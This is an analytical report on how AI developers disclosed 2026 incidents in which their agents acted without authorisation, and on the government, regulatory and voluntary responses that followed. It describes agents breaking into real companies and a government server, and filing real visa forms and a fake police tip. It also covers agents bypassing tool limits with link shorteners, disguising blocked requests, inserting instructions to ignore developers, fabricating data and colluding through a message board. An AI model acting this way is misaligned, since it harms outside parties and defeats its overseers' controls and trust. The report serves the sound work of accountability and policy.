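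The messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. By then, officials had their own interest in controlling the timing. They may have had a good reason, since attackers can use a flaw that is announced before it is repaired, and Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September. But the risk of attack also counts against OpenAI's delay. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw on 15 September, so the flaw had presumably stayed open for the 29 days that OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not. Anyone else who found it in that time could have used it.

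OpenAI later apologised for how it had handled the breach. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the company admitted in its apology that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

In one respect, the Medicare case is the best evidence so far that a developer will report itself without a legal threat. Nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion in the 83 days before OpenAI wrote to it, and the agency might never have found out otherwise. The Hugging Face incident was much easier to admit because it was already close to being exposed.

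However, the chance of discovery had recently risen. OpenAI sent the email five days after it had confirmed the wiki incident and said that it was still notifying affected parties. Researchers were searching the web for traces of its agents, and 15 state attorneys general had told it to preserve documents about earlier intrusions. The email may have been part of a notification programme that OpenAI had planned for weeks, or a response to the week's bad publicity. The released messages come from the government's side and don't show which. If the email was part of the programme that OpenAI mentioned on 5 September, the company had classed an intrusion into a government website as one of its "less significant" cases.

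The Australian government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies. It also plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, and Information Age writes that the incident gave it more reason to do so. No Australian court or regulator appears to have penalised OpenAI by early December. In the short run, OpenAI apologised and lost some trust in Canberra. The whole industry may later face new legal duties, since news of the incident strengthened the case for regulation rather than pre-empting it.

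### Gemini and the outside tester

The Gemini intrusions happened in May, when an outside company, Irregular, was testing the model's hacking skills. Gemini was supposed to attack fictional companies, but an unintended internet connection let it reach real ones. It got into three of them by guessing a password or using credentials it found online. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that one of the fictional companies had the same name as a real one.

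Google did not learn of Gemini's three intrusions until weeks after they happened. Irregular alerted the company in late July, after the news that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Senjo M R (2026), in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*. Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* sent it questions. It confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, the day the newspaper published its story.

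Google said the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real company. It compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), relaying The Verge, reports that Google regarded the episode as "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately".

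If the model recognised a real company and withdrew, as Google describes, it did much of what a developer would want. That would make the incident less serious than the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents carried on after they already had the answers to their test.

The comparison with a bug bounty is less convincing. A company that runs a bounty programme invites people to look for flaws and sets the terms, but these three companies had invited nobody. A bounty hunter is also paid for reporting flaws to the company, whereas nobody could tell these companies about the intrusions before late July, because Irregular and Google had not noticed them or had not passed them on. Adkins said that Google's security team had contacted the affected organisations, but Google has not published the date.

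Outsiders also cannot check Google's account. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) points out that Google named neither the three companies nor the version of Gemini. Outsiders therefore have only Google's word that the model did no damage. An affected company could confirm or contradict this, but only by revealing that it had an easily guessed password or had left credentials in public view.

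Irregular had also tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the same fault had let all of them reach the internet. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) quotes Irregular confirming that the four developers' breaches were one issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. The developers had much the same information at about the same time, and no law clearly specified what they had to publish, so comparing their decisions is a fair way to see how developers use their discretion.

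Anthropic disclosed its incidents quickly. After OpenAI's admission in July, it searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. It notified Irregular and the companies on a Monday and published an account that Thursday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The incidents at OpenAI and Meta were public by August. Google disclosed nothing until the second half of September, and then only in response to a newspaper.

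Anthropic's disclosure was fast but incomplete, because Anthropic did not name the companies either. Still, it shows that a developer can tell the victims and the public within the same week, even when facts are still coming in and a supplier is partly to blame.

Constantin argues that the staggered announcements misled people by making a supplier-management problem, a single badly configured test environment, look like four laboratories losing control of four very capable models. The public had read about separate breakouts for weeks before Irregular said publicly that they were connected. The shared fault explains how the models got online, but it does not fully explain why they then broke into real businesses, and Constantin accepts that the outcomes were not harmless. OpenAI attributed its own cases to instructions that described the environment to its models as a simulation.

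Google's silence had little effect on the repair. Irregular said in September that it had fixed all known issues on its side weeks earlier. But others lost the chance to learn from a fourth case that the fault lay with the tester's environment, and that any other developer using a similar arrangement should check it. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Other developers and testers could easily have a similar problem.

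### Testing the explanations against the dates

OpenAI said it disclosed the Medicare incident late because its investigation was unfinished. The best argument against that reason is how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach in July. It told Hugging Face and the public within a day of linking its agents to the breach, then investigated for five more weeks and corrected its early errors without any obvious harm to the inquiry.

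A more reasonable version of the argument is that a search through billions of runs will turn up many events that look like intrusions, and a developer that writes to every possible victim immediately will waste a lot of other people's time. Services Australia needed four days to confirm a real flaw. A developer could reasonably spend several days on its own checks before notifying a possible victim. But four weeks is hard to justify for an incident that the security team had already documented, and the apology suggests that OpenAI came to agree.

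Google said its model did no damage, but a developer usually cannot judge that alone. It can see what its agent did, but usually not what the agent's changes broke on another company's systems or how long staff spent investigating a strange login. OpenAI likewise could not have known, without asking, how much work its agents had created for DseWiki's moderator. The moderator first noticed spam on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, tens of hours in all, according to Business Today (2026). Reuters reported only that the site's operator had spent "hours" cleaning up. Either amount is minor compared with a hospital losing its records, but it was still a burden that OpenAI's agents imposed on a stranger.

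The dates weaken Google's argument further. Google disclosed nothing in early August and confirmed everything on 18 September, and the only known change in between was that a newspaper had asked. The absence of damage was presumably just as clear in early August, so although it can justify a decision not to publish, it doesn't explain why Google changed that decision.

OpenAI has a stronger complaint, that there was no agreed standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, but that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's reporting categories. California's law is no clearer. Some agents on the wiki shared a way to disguise blocked internet requests as legitimate traffic, which looks like deception to get around a developer's controls, but Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met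 the law's definition.

But the lack of a standard for public reports does not explain why Leitner had heard nothing by the second week of September, because a company does not need an industry framework to tell a website's owner that its software has been posting there. Nor does it explain the Medicare delay. An agent had exploited a flaw in a government server, which is an ordinary security matter, and OpenAI had distinguished such matters from misalignment when it explained its silence about the wiki.

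OpenAI and Google also kept quiet for opposite reasons. OpenAI saw the wiki episode as misalignment, and so as a topic for research papers, while Google withheld the Gemini intrusions partly because it did not see them as misalignment. If an incident can stay private whether or not it is misalignment, the classification does very little to determine what gets disclosed. Both companies chose their categories after the event, and no outsider reviewed the choice.

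The explanations call for different remedies. A deadline addresses delays caused by an unfinished investigation, especially if the law accepts a short first notice and a fuller account later, as Arnold and Llerena propose. It has no effect on a company that has decided there is nothing to report. To cover that case, the law has to define reportable events by what the agent did rather than by the developer's view of the harm.

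Representative Moran's bill in the US Congress takes that approach. Its seven-day deadline would have required a report on the Medicare breach by 19 August, 22 days before OpenAI's email. Google would have had to report by 7 August at the latest, although it might have relied on the bill's exemption for deliberately provoked behaviour.

Those reports would have gone in confidence to the US Commerce Department, and Services Australia would have learned of its open server only if the department had passed on the warning. The EU's code also sends reports to regulators, so it would have depended on them in the same way. The owner of a breached system would benefit most from a duty on developers to tell it directly, within days, through a channel that someone is sure to read.

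## Anthropic's October 2026 report and the US federal response

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had hacked a server, worked around restrictions and submitted forms on real websites when they should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The White House responded the same day by demanding that every AI company report its incidents immediately. Five days later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI.

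The FTC's investigation was already under way when the report came out, and much of the criticism concerned how long Anthropic had taken to find and report the incidents. Both facts make it less likely that the government was punishing Anthropic for its honesty.

### Anthropic's earlier disclosures

Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents over the summer. On 30 July, it reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during Irregular's hacking tests. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have got online, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

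The search missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records from tests, training and other work. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

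Outsiders can calculate a rate from these totals, but it depends heavily on which total they use. Four intrusions in 481 million records is about one in 120 million, while three in the original 141,000 is one in 47,000. The second figure is a better guide to what Claude does in a hacking test with an accidental internet connection, because most of the 481 million records showed no sign that Claude could have reached a real company.

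By 9 September, Claude models had also sent 20 visa applications to the State Department and a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia, but Anthropic did not discover this until later that month. The wider search may have excluded those tests, or anything milder than a break-in. Anthropic's statement was still true, since it concerned only incidents as serious as the first four, but many readers would have taken it to mean that nothing else had gone wrong.

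### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It sent one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a State Department official said the department had processed none of them and the model had not hacked its systems.

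In July, a Claude model posed as someone with knowledge of an unsolved murder and sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, as *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports. According to Fortune, the tip was marked as spam, so it probably took little of the detectives' time. A more convincing tip could have led them to investigate an innocent person.

| | Visa applications | Police tip |
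|---|---|---|
| Claude acted | One in May, 19 in August | July |
| Anthropic detected it | Late September | Late September |
| Anthropic told the recipient | 8 October | Early October |
| The public learned of it | 9 October | 9 October |

The Philadelphia police complained of a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

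Anthropic was not especially quick to notify the government after detection either. If Representative Moran's bill had been law and had covered the visa applications, its seven-day deadline would have expired by 7 October, a day before Anthropic told the State Department.

### What the report left out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes incidents beyond those involving forms. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and reached data that required an access token or payment. In other cases, it used link shorteners to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages. Anthropic said that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the summer's break-ins.

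Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because Anthropic named none of the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It said it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and that the organisations had asked not to be named. The first reason makes sense for a server with a basic flaw, but little sense for a visa form that anyone can open and fill in. The organisations' request could still explain that omission, although the State Department and the Philadelphia police soon confirmed their cases.

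Claude's server incident may be the most important in the report. An OpenAI agent did something similar to Australia's Medicare portal, and the Australian prime minister announced that breach himself. But the public knows far less about the server incident than about Claude's visa applications, which were easier to describe and had a famous recipient.

### What Anthropic changed

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October incidents. Without that access, a model being evaluated cannot submit a real visa application. However, the change does not cover ordinary internal use, where some of the reported actions happened, and a company that sells web-browsing agents will eventually want to test them on the live web.

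Anthropic had already made larger changes over the summer, which it described on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

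It also wrote rules for outside testers. They should tell a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no internet access. Anthropic had found that in the July incidents, models that were told their environment was a simulation may have explained away evidence that they had reached real systems. Testers should also confirm that each task is possible, because agents often look for another route when their target is offline.

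The broken practice form caused exactly this problem. Claude sent 19 of the 20 visa applications in August, while Anthropic was making these changes. Anthropic had recognised the danger, but it wrote the new rules for hacking tests, where the danger had first caused serious trouble. It said it was following the rules internally too, but they did not cover filling in a form.

### "Not optional"

The White House replied through the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, a senior defence official. Anthropic contacted the Force on 9 October, a day after telling the State Department.

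The Force told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to repair any harm. It then told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, fix the damage and cooperate with law enforcement. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in the statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

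The statement lacked most of what would make a demand enforceable. It set no penalty, gave no deadline more exact than "immediately" and did not define an incident. The Force called reporting a "critical national security obligation" and mentioned its memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, but it cited no statute. Fischer and Presta found no statute that clearly requires such reports.

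A company would still be unwise to ignore the statement. The government can investigate possible crimes, and Ferguson's agency can issue subpoenas. But these powers existed before the statement, and none depends on whether a company reports immediately.

The demand may even have made reporting less attractive in the short run. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the Force made reporting worse for developers when it publicly described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, a much harsher description than the State Department official's account of unprocessed forms. A developer with an undisclosed incident that week had just seen another company report itself and be accused of fraud. The Force also threatened a larger loss for concealment, but it didn't say how large and had not yet done anything to make discovery more likely.

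The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It assigned Michael to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks including "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so Michael's system may depend on the companies' cooperation.

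Michael will have to decide how serious an incident must be before a company reports it. If every evasion of a restriction counted, Anthropic would have to file a report each time Claude shortened a web address to get around its page-fetching tool. Developers that search millions of records could send officials more reports than they can read, making the serious ones easy to miss.

### The voluntary practices

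The day after the Force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on AI incidents. They describe the guidance as voluntary and reporting as good practice, although the federal government had also told developers that week that reporting was compulsory.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent's uninstructed actions compromise its operator's controls, including implicit ones. Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble a control incident, because Anthropic had set the model to work on a practice form and it went to the live one.

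If a network filter had stopped Claude just before it submitted the real visa form, that would probably have been a near miss, which the agencies define by a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Neither California's law nor Moran's bill covers near misses of this kind, but the federal guidance, according to Hoefer, opens channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with the agencies.

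The web-address trick is harder to classify. Claude got around a limit on one of its tools, which fits the definition, but the action also has to be "significant". The agencies leave a scoring system for severity to future work, so two developers could reach different answers about the same behaviour.

Only the last three of the guidance's ten practices concern disclosure, whether to affected parties, the government or the public. The others are mainly about preventing and investigating incidents. They include restricting agents to an approved list of websites, checking that containment works before restarting a test, keeping logs that agents cannot tamper with, and finding the root cause of each incident.

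One of the less obvious recommendations is a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer. The German wiki's moderator could have used such a channel at OpenAI to complain in early June, more than a month before the Hugging Face breach.

### How the FTC can use a company's own statements

A company's public promise to follow voluntary practices can have legal consequences. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In general, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the agency need not prove that the company meant to deceive them.

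The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer, as Walker (2026) reported on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, the agency issued subpoenas to both companies, as Curi (2026) revealed in *Scoop*. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations.

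Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The request for marketing materials shows how a deception case might work. Suppose a developer advertises from March that it watches everything its agents do, then reports in October that one of them filed false forms in May and that it did not find out until September. The report is evidence that the advertisement was false. If the company kept running the advertisement after September, the report also helps to show that it knew the claim was false, so more exact dates make a disclosure more useful to the FTC.

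Anthropic made admissions of this kind in its August post. It wrote that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally reviewed only a sample of records after the fact. To prove deception, the FTC would also need to find a promise to consumers that this statement contradicts, and subpoenas are a good way to look for one.

A case would face other obstacles. The models in the July incidents ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public versions, so the company could argue that their behaviour is weak evidence about the product its customers buy. If the FTC called the conduct unfair instead of deceptive, it would have to show substantial harm to consumers, which would be difficult because nobody processed the forms. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually seeks an order requiring changes and can then pursue fines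 if the company violates the order.

Publishing less would not remove the risk, because hiding an incident while advertising safety can itself be deceptive. A company worried about that risk could instead make fewer promises. This would not make its agents safer, but customers would be less likely to rely on claims the company could not support.

### Did candour or delay draw the scrutiny?

Anthropic arguably suffered for its candour. Neither the State Department nor the Philadelphia police appears to have traced the forms to Anthropic before the company got in touch. Without that call, the Force would have had no Anthropic incident to respond to on 9 October, and its first action might have concerned someone else. The first reported subpoenas also went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published detailed accounts of their failures. Google, which had said nothing about Gemini's intrusions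 until a newspaper asked, is not named in the reports of those subpoenas.

But the comparison with Google is weak evidence. OpenAI's agents had caused the most serious known incident, so the FTC would have had reason to start with OpenAI in any case. The agency told CBS News that its investigation also covered other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny.

The order of events also counts against this explanation. The FTC's investigation was public nine days before Anthropic's October report, so the report cannot have caused it, although the July disclosures may have. Walker links the investigation to scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. The Philadelphia police complained about the delay, and the Force listed "delayed notification" first among the things it would not tolerate.

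The break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July were more serious than the October incidents, but it told the victims and the public within days of finding them. The federal response was milder, and the administration's approach stayed voluntary, at least in name, until October. This fits the idea that officials cared mainly about delay, but the comparison is rough. By October the victims included the federal government, the Force existed and needed a first case, and the public had read about several more incidents. Any of these could explain the harsher tone.

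Anthropic probably could not have kept the incidents secret for long. It discovered them in late September, and on 14 October the FTC demanded documents about security incidents. If Anthropic had said nothing, it would have had to hand over records of its model misusing government websites and explain why it had not told the agencies concerned. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to disclose bad news first. As with OpenAI's admission in July, the chance of discovery was high, so Anthropic's October report is weak evidence of what it would do if it expected nobody to find out.

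Officials seem to have objected mostly to the delay, which they knew about only because Anthropic had told them. The police counted from July, when Claude sent the tip, though Anthropic was unaware of it for most of the time since then. This could discourage other developers from searching their old records, because a company that reports what it finds will be blamed for the whole delay, criticism it could have avoided by not searching.

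The EU's September requests to more than 30 companies eased a similar problem. Regulators could go further by asking every developer how often it checks its old records.

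## Voluntary commitments and companies' own reporting rules

AI companies have promised governments that they will share information about the risks of their models, mainly in July 2023, May 2024 and September 2026. None of these promises sets a deadline for reporting an incident or a penalty for hiding one. OpenAI went further in September 2026 by publishing its own reporting rules, which say it should describe simpler cases publicly within six or 12 business days. No outside body appears to check whether OpenAI meets these deadlines.

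### What companies promised governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. In the commitment closest to incident reporting, companies agreed to share information with governments and each other about safety concerns, dangerous capabilities and "attempts to circumvent safeguards", according to Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The drafters probably meant people who trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, but the phrase also covers AI agents' own attempts to get around safeguards, which occurred in 2026.

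A company that broke these commitments faced no penalty, and the White House created no way to monitor compliance. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. It is unclear whether a state law such as California's counts as such a regulation, so a company could argue that its promise to share information has already lapsed.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, they promised to write policies explaining how they would assess risks and at what thresholds they would act to reduce them. The Seoul text adds little on incidents beyond the 2023 promise to work towards sharing information. Transformer noted that the US still had no binding rules to make companies keep their promises. California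 has since required large developers to publish a risk framework and follow it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to test the controls, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) mentions no promise to report incidents to anyone outside the company. An auditor might well find an incident that staff had missed, but would report it to the company's board.

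Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no fine. He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort. The text also says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page accord as Washington's response to the year's safety failures. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Six of the leading US companies joined, which came close to the near-universal participation that reduced support for strict regulation in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. But the accord did not settle how incident reporting should work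 even within the White House, which told companies ten days later that notification was "not optional".

### Did companies keep the 2023 promises?

Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance with the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, not press reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers used only material they had gathered by the end of 2024.

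The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple came bottom with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, which California's law treats as a possible critical safety incident. Their average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. These scores are better evidence of what companies publish than of how well they protect their models. A zero could mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security and kept the details private, which is often sensible. Some of the signatories also largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

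The scores are also little evidence of whether a company reports its failures. The four indicators on information sharing cover whether the company shares information with governments and other companies, and whether it takes part in a forum that does so. None covers what the company did after a particular incident. A developer could get full marks on all four without disclosing that its agent had broken into someone's server. OpenAI's high score is therefore compatible with its late disclosures in 2026.

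Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and allow the public to verify them. For example, six months after signing, companies could publish a report on what they had done. They also want to know what companies changed because of a commitment, since a company can easily promise what it already does. Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies had already taken or promised some of the 2026 accord's measures.

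The Trump administration's other voluntary scheme was even harder to verify because outsiders could not see its rules. In August 2026 the administration was preparing a framework for vetting new models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that might take part.

### OpenAI's reporting rules

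OpenAI promised reporting rules on 5 September 2026, when it confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki. It published the rules 11 days later, writing in the post that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

The rules cover misalignment, which OpenAI had previously treated as a research topic. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff review it and assign it to one of three tracks. The last column of the table converts OpenAI's business days into calendar days, ignoring public holidays.

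| Track | Time to publication | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days | 8 to 10 |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days | 16 to 18 |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed limit | Open-ended |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. It may also delay the details for security or legal reasons, or to give someone time to fix a flaw. When staff are unsure how much an incident matters, the rules favour publishing it.

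These deadlines are longer than the five days that the EU's code of practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. But reports under the code go to authorities, as The Next Web points out, whereas OpenAI's are public. The actual wait also depends on when the counting starts. If it starts when staff choose a track, the deadline doesn't include the weeks before anyone notices or reviews a case.

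The longest track generally applies to complex cases involving third parties, which are often those outsiders most need to hear about. The Medicare breach is an example. OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach six days before publishing the rules, but did not include it among the incidents it disclosed alongside them. OpenAI had a good reason to wait because the agency was still repairing the flaw. But a publication deadline would not have made OpenAI warn the agency sooner.

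OpenAI published six incidents with the rules, all of them from training runs or unreleased research models:

- A model from the Astra family added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it writes for its own later use, including instructions to ignore its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
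- A model that was looking for company earnings found someone's exposed access key online and used it. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-sharing sites without asking the user, once in October 2025 and once in January 2026.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal OpenAI software store as a message board to swap answers.
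- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

Most of these incidents seem minor compared with the break-ins, but they are useful warnings. The internal message board resembles how agents communicated before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had published an early example of agents coordinating across supposedly separate training runs, other developers could have checked for it. OpenAI disclosed the oldest of the six incidents about 11 months after it happened.

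Fried and Sabin describe only an internal check on compliance, in which an employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. This helps if a middle manager is blocking the report, but not if the leaders want to keep the incident quiet. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

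The accord's external auditors could provide a better check. An auditor could randomly sample the cases employees had flagged, see how staff had classified each one, and count how many OpenAI had published on time. That would be fairly cheap, but the public would learn the result only if the board chose to release it.

### How the rules compare with other company policies

OpenAI already had a broader policy on incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company keeps a response plan for AI safety incidents, which staff may learn about from monitoring tools, colleagues, users, regulators or the press. Staff investigate each incident, then decide whether a law requires a report and whether other outreach is "advisable", including under voluntary commitments. The framework refers to legal deadlines but sets none of its own.

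The September rules also cover more of OpenAI's research than the framework, which the company wrote to satisfy regulators. The framework applies to certain released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. All six incidents in September came from research models or training, so the framework might not have covered some of them.

Anthropic, by contrast, published detailed accounts of its incidents in 2026, and it also reports how often its models misbehave in tests. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding, released with Claude Opus 5.5, that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in experiments where it could not solve the task any other way. Anthropic had also commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour.

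Rates like these show how often a problem occurs, which OpenAI's six case reports do not. But they come from tests that Anthropic designed, and they don't show whether a model has harmed anyone outside the company. An account of a real incident can show this, so ideally a developer publishes both.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable timetable. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. Google confirmed Gemini's intrusions only after a newspaper asked about them, which also suggests that it had no published deadline to meet.

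### Where to set the threshold for publication

Ten days after OpenAI published its six incidents, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents. In each, a model had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a restriction, creating a message board or trying to avoid monitoring. Some of these attempts had failed, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Some came from exercises in which companies deliberately tried to make a model misbehave.

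The total is large partly because developers run so many tests. If a model misbehaves in 1.5 per cent of runs, a million runs produce 15,000 cases. Real rates are probably lower outside tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but even a rate of one in a thousand would produce 1,000 cases in a million runs.

No company could usefully publish all of these cases. A developer with 10,000 cases and 12 business days to publish them would have to publish more than 800 a day, and hardly anyone would read them. The developer needs a threshold for publication, and small differences in that threshold can greatly change what the public sees.

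Suppose a developer's staff flag 20,000 cases in a year. In 400 of them an agent reached an outside system, in 40 it changed something there, and in three it caused damage that the owner noticed. The developer could truthfully announce three, 40 or 400 incidents. If it reported 40 one year and three the next, it would appear much safer even if it had only raised its threshold, so readers need to know what the developer counts as an incident as well as the total.

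California alleges that OpenAI had about 80 incidents and made 27 of them public. OpenAI could argue that the others were too minor to publish. Unless it stated a threshold before the incidents happened, outsiders cannot judge whether it applied a consistent standard or left out the embarrassing ones.

OpenAI's rules favour publication in doubtful cases, but they do not fully solve this because staff still judge what counts as misalignment and which cases deserve a report. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. One approach would be to publish a full account of every case in which an agent affected an outside system, along with counts of the other cases by type and the number of runs. Readers could then see whether serious incidents fell because models became safer or because the definition of "serious"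 became stricter.

### Arguments for and against voluntary rules

Speed is the most obvious advantage of voluntary rules. OpenAI wrote its rules within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, while New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027 and Congress has not passed either federal bill. People who spoke to Transformer about the 2023 commitments also thought voluntary measures were a good first step because they were quick and flexible and let policymakers see possible policies in practice.

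Voluntary reports can also be more informative. Most of the six September incidents would probably not have been reportable under California's or the EU's law, because they harmed nobody and did not come close to causing a catastrophe. A lawyer filling in a compulsory form has good reason to write as little as the law allows. Wang and colleagues suggest that voluntary measures can work well partly because companies can pursue aims other than minimising their legal risk.

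Lawmakers can learn from the results before they write a law. If OpenAI's employees flag 2,000 cases in six months and the company can publish only 50 on time, Congress will have a better idea of how broad a reporting duty can be. But lawmakers will learn this only if OpenAI releases the number of cases flagged, and nothing requires it to.

The main argument against voluntary rules is that the company chooses which incidents to publish. It can look candid by publishing many small failures while leaving out the one that would lose it a large customer. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

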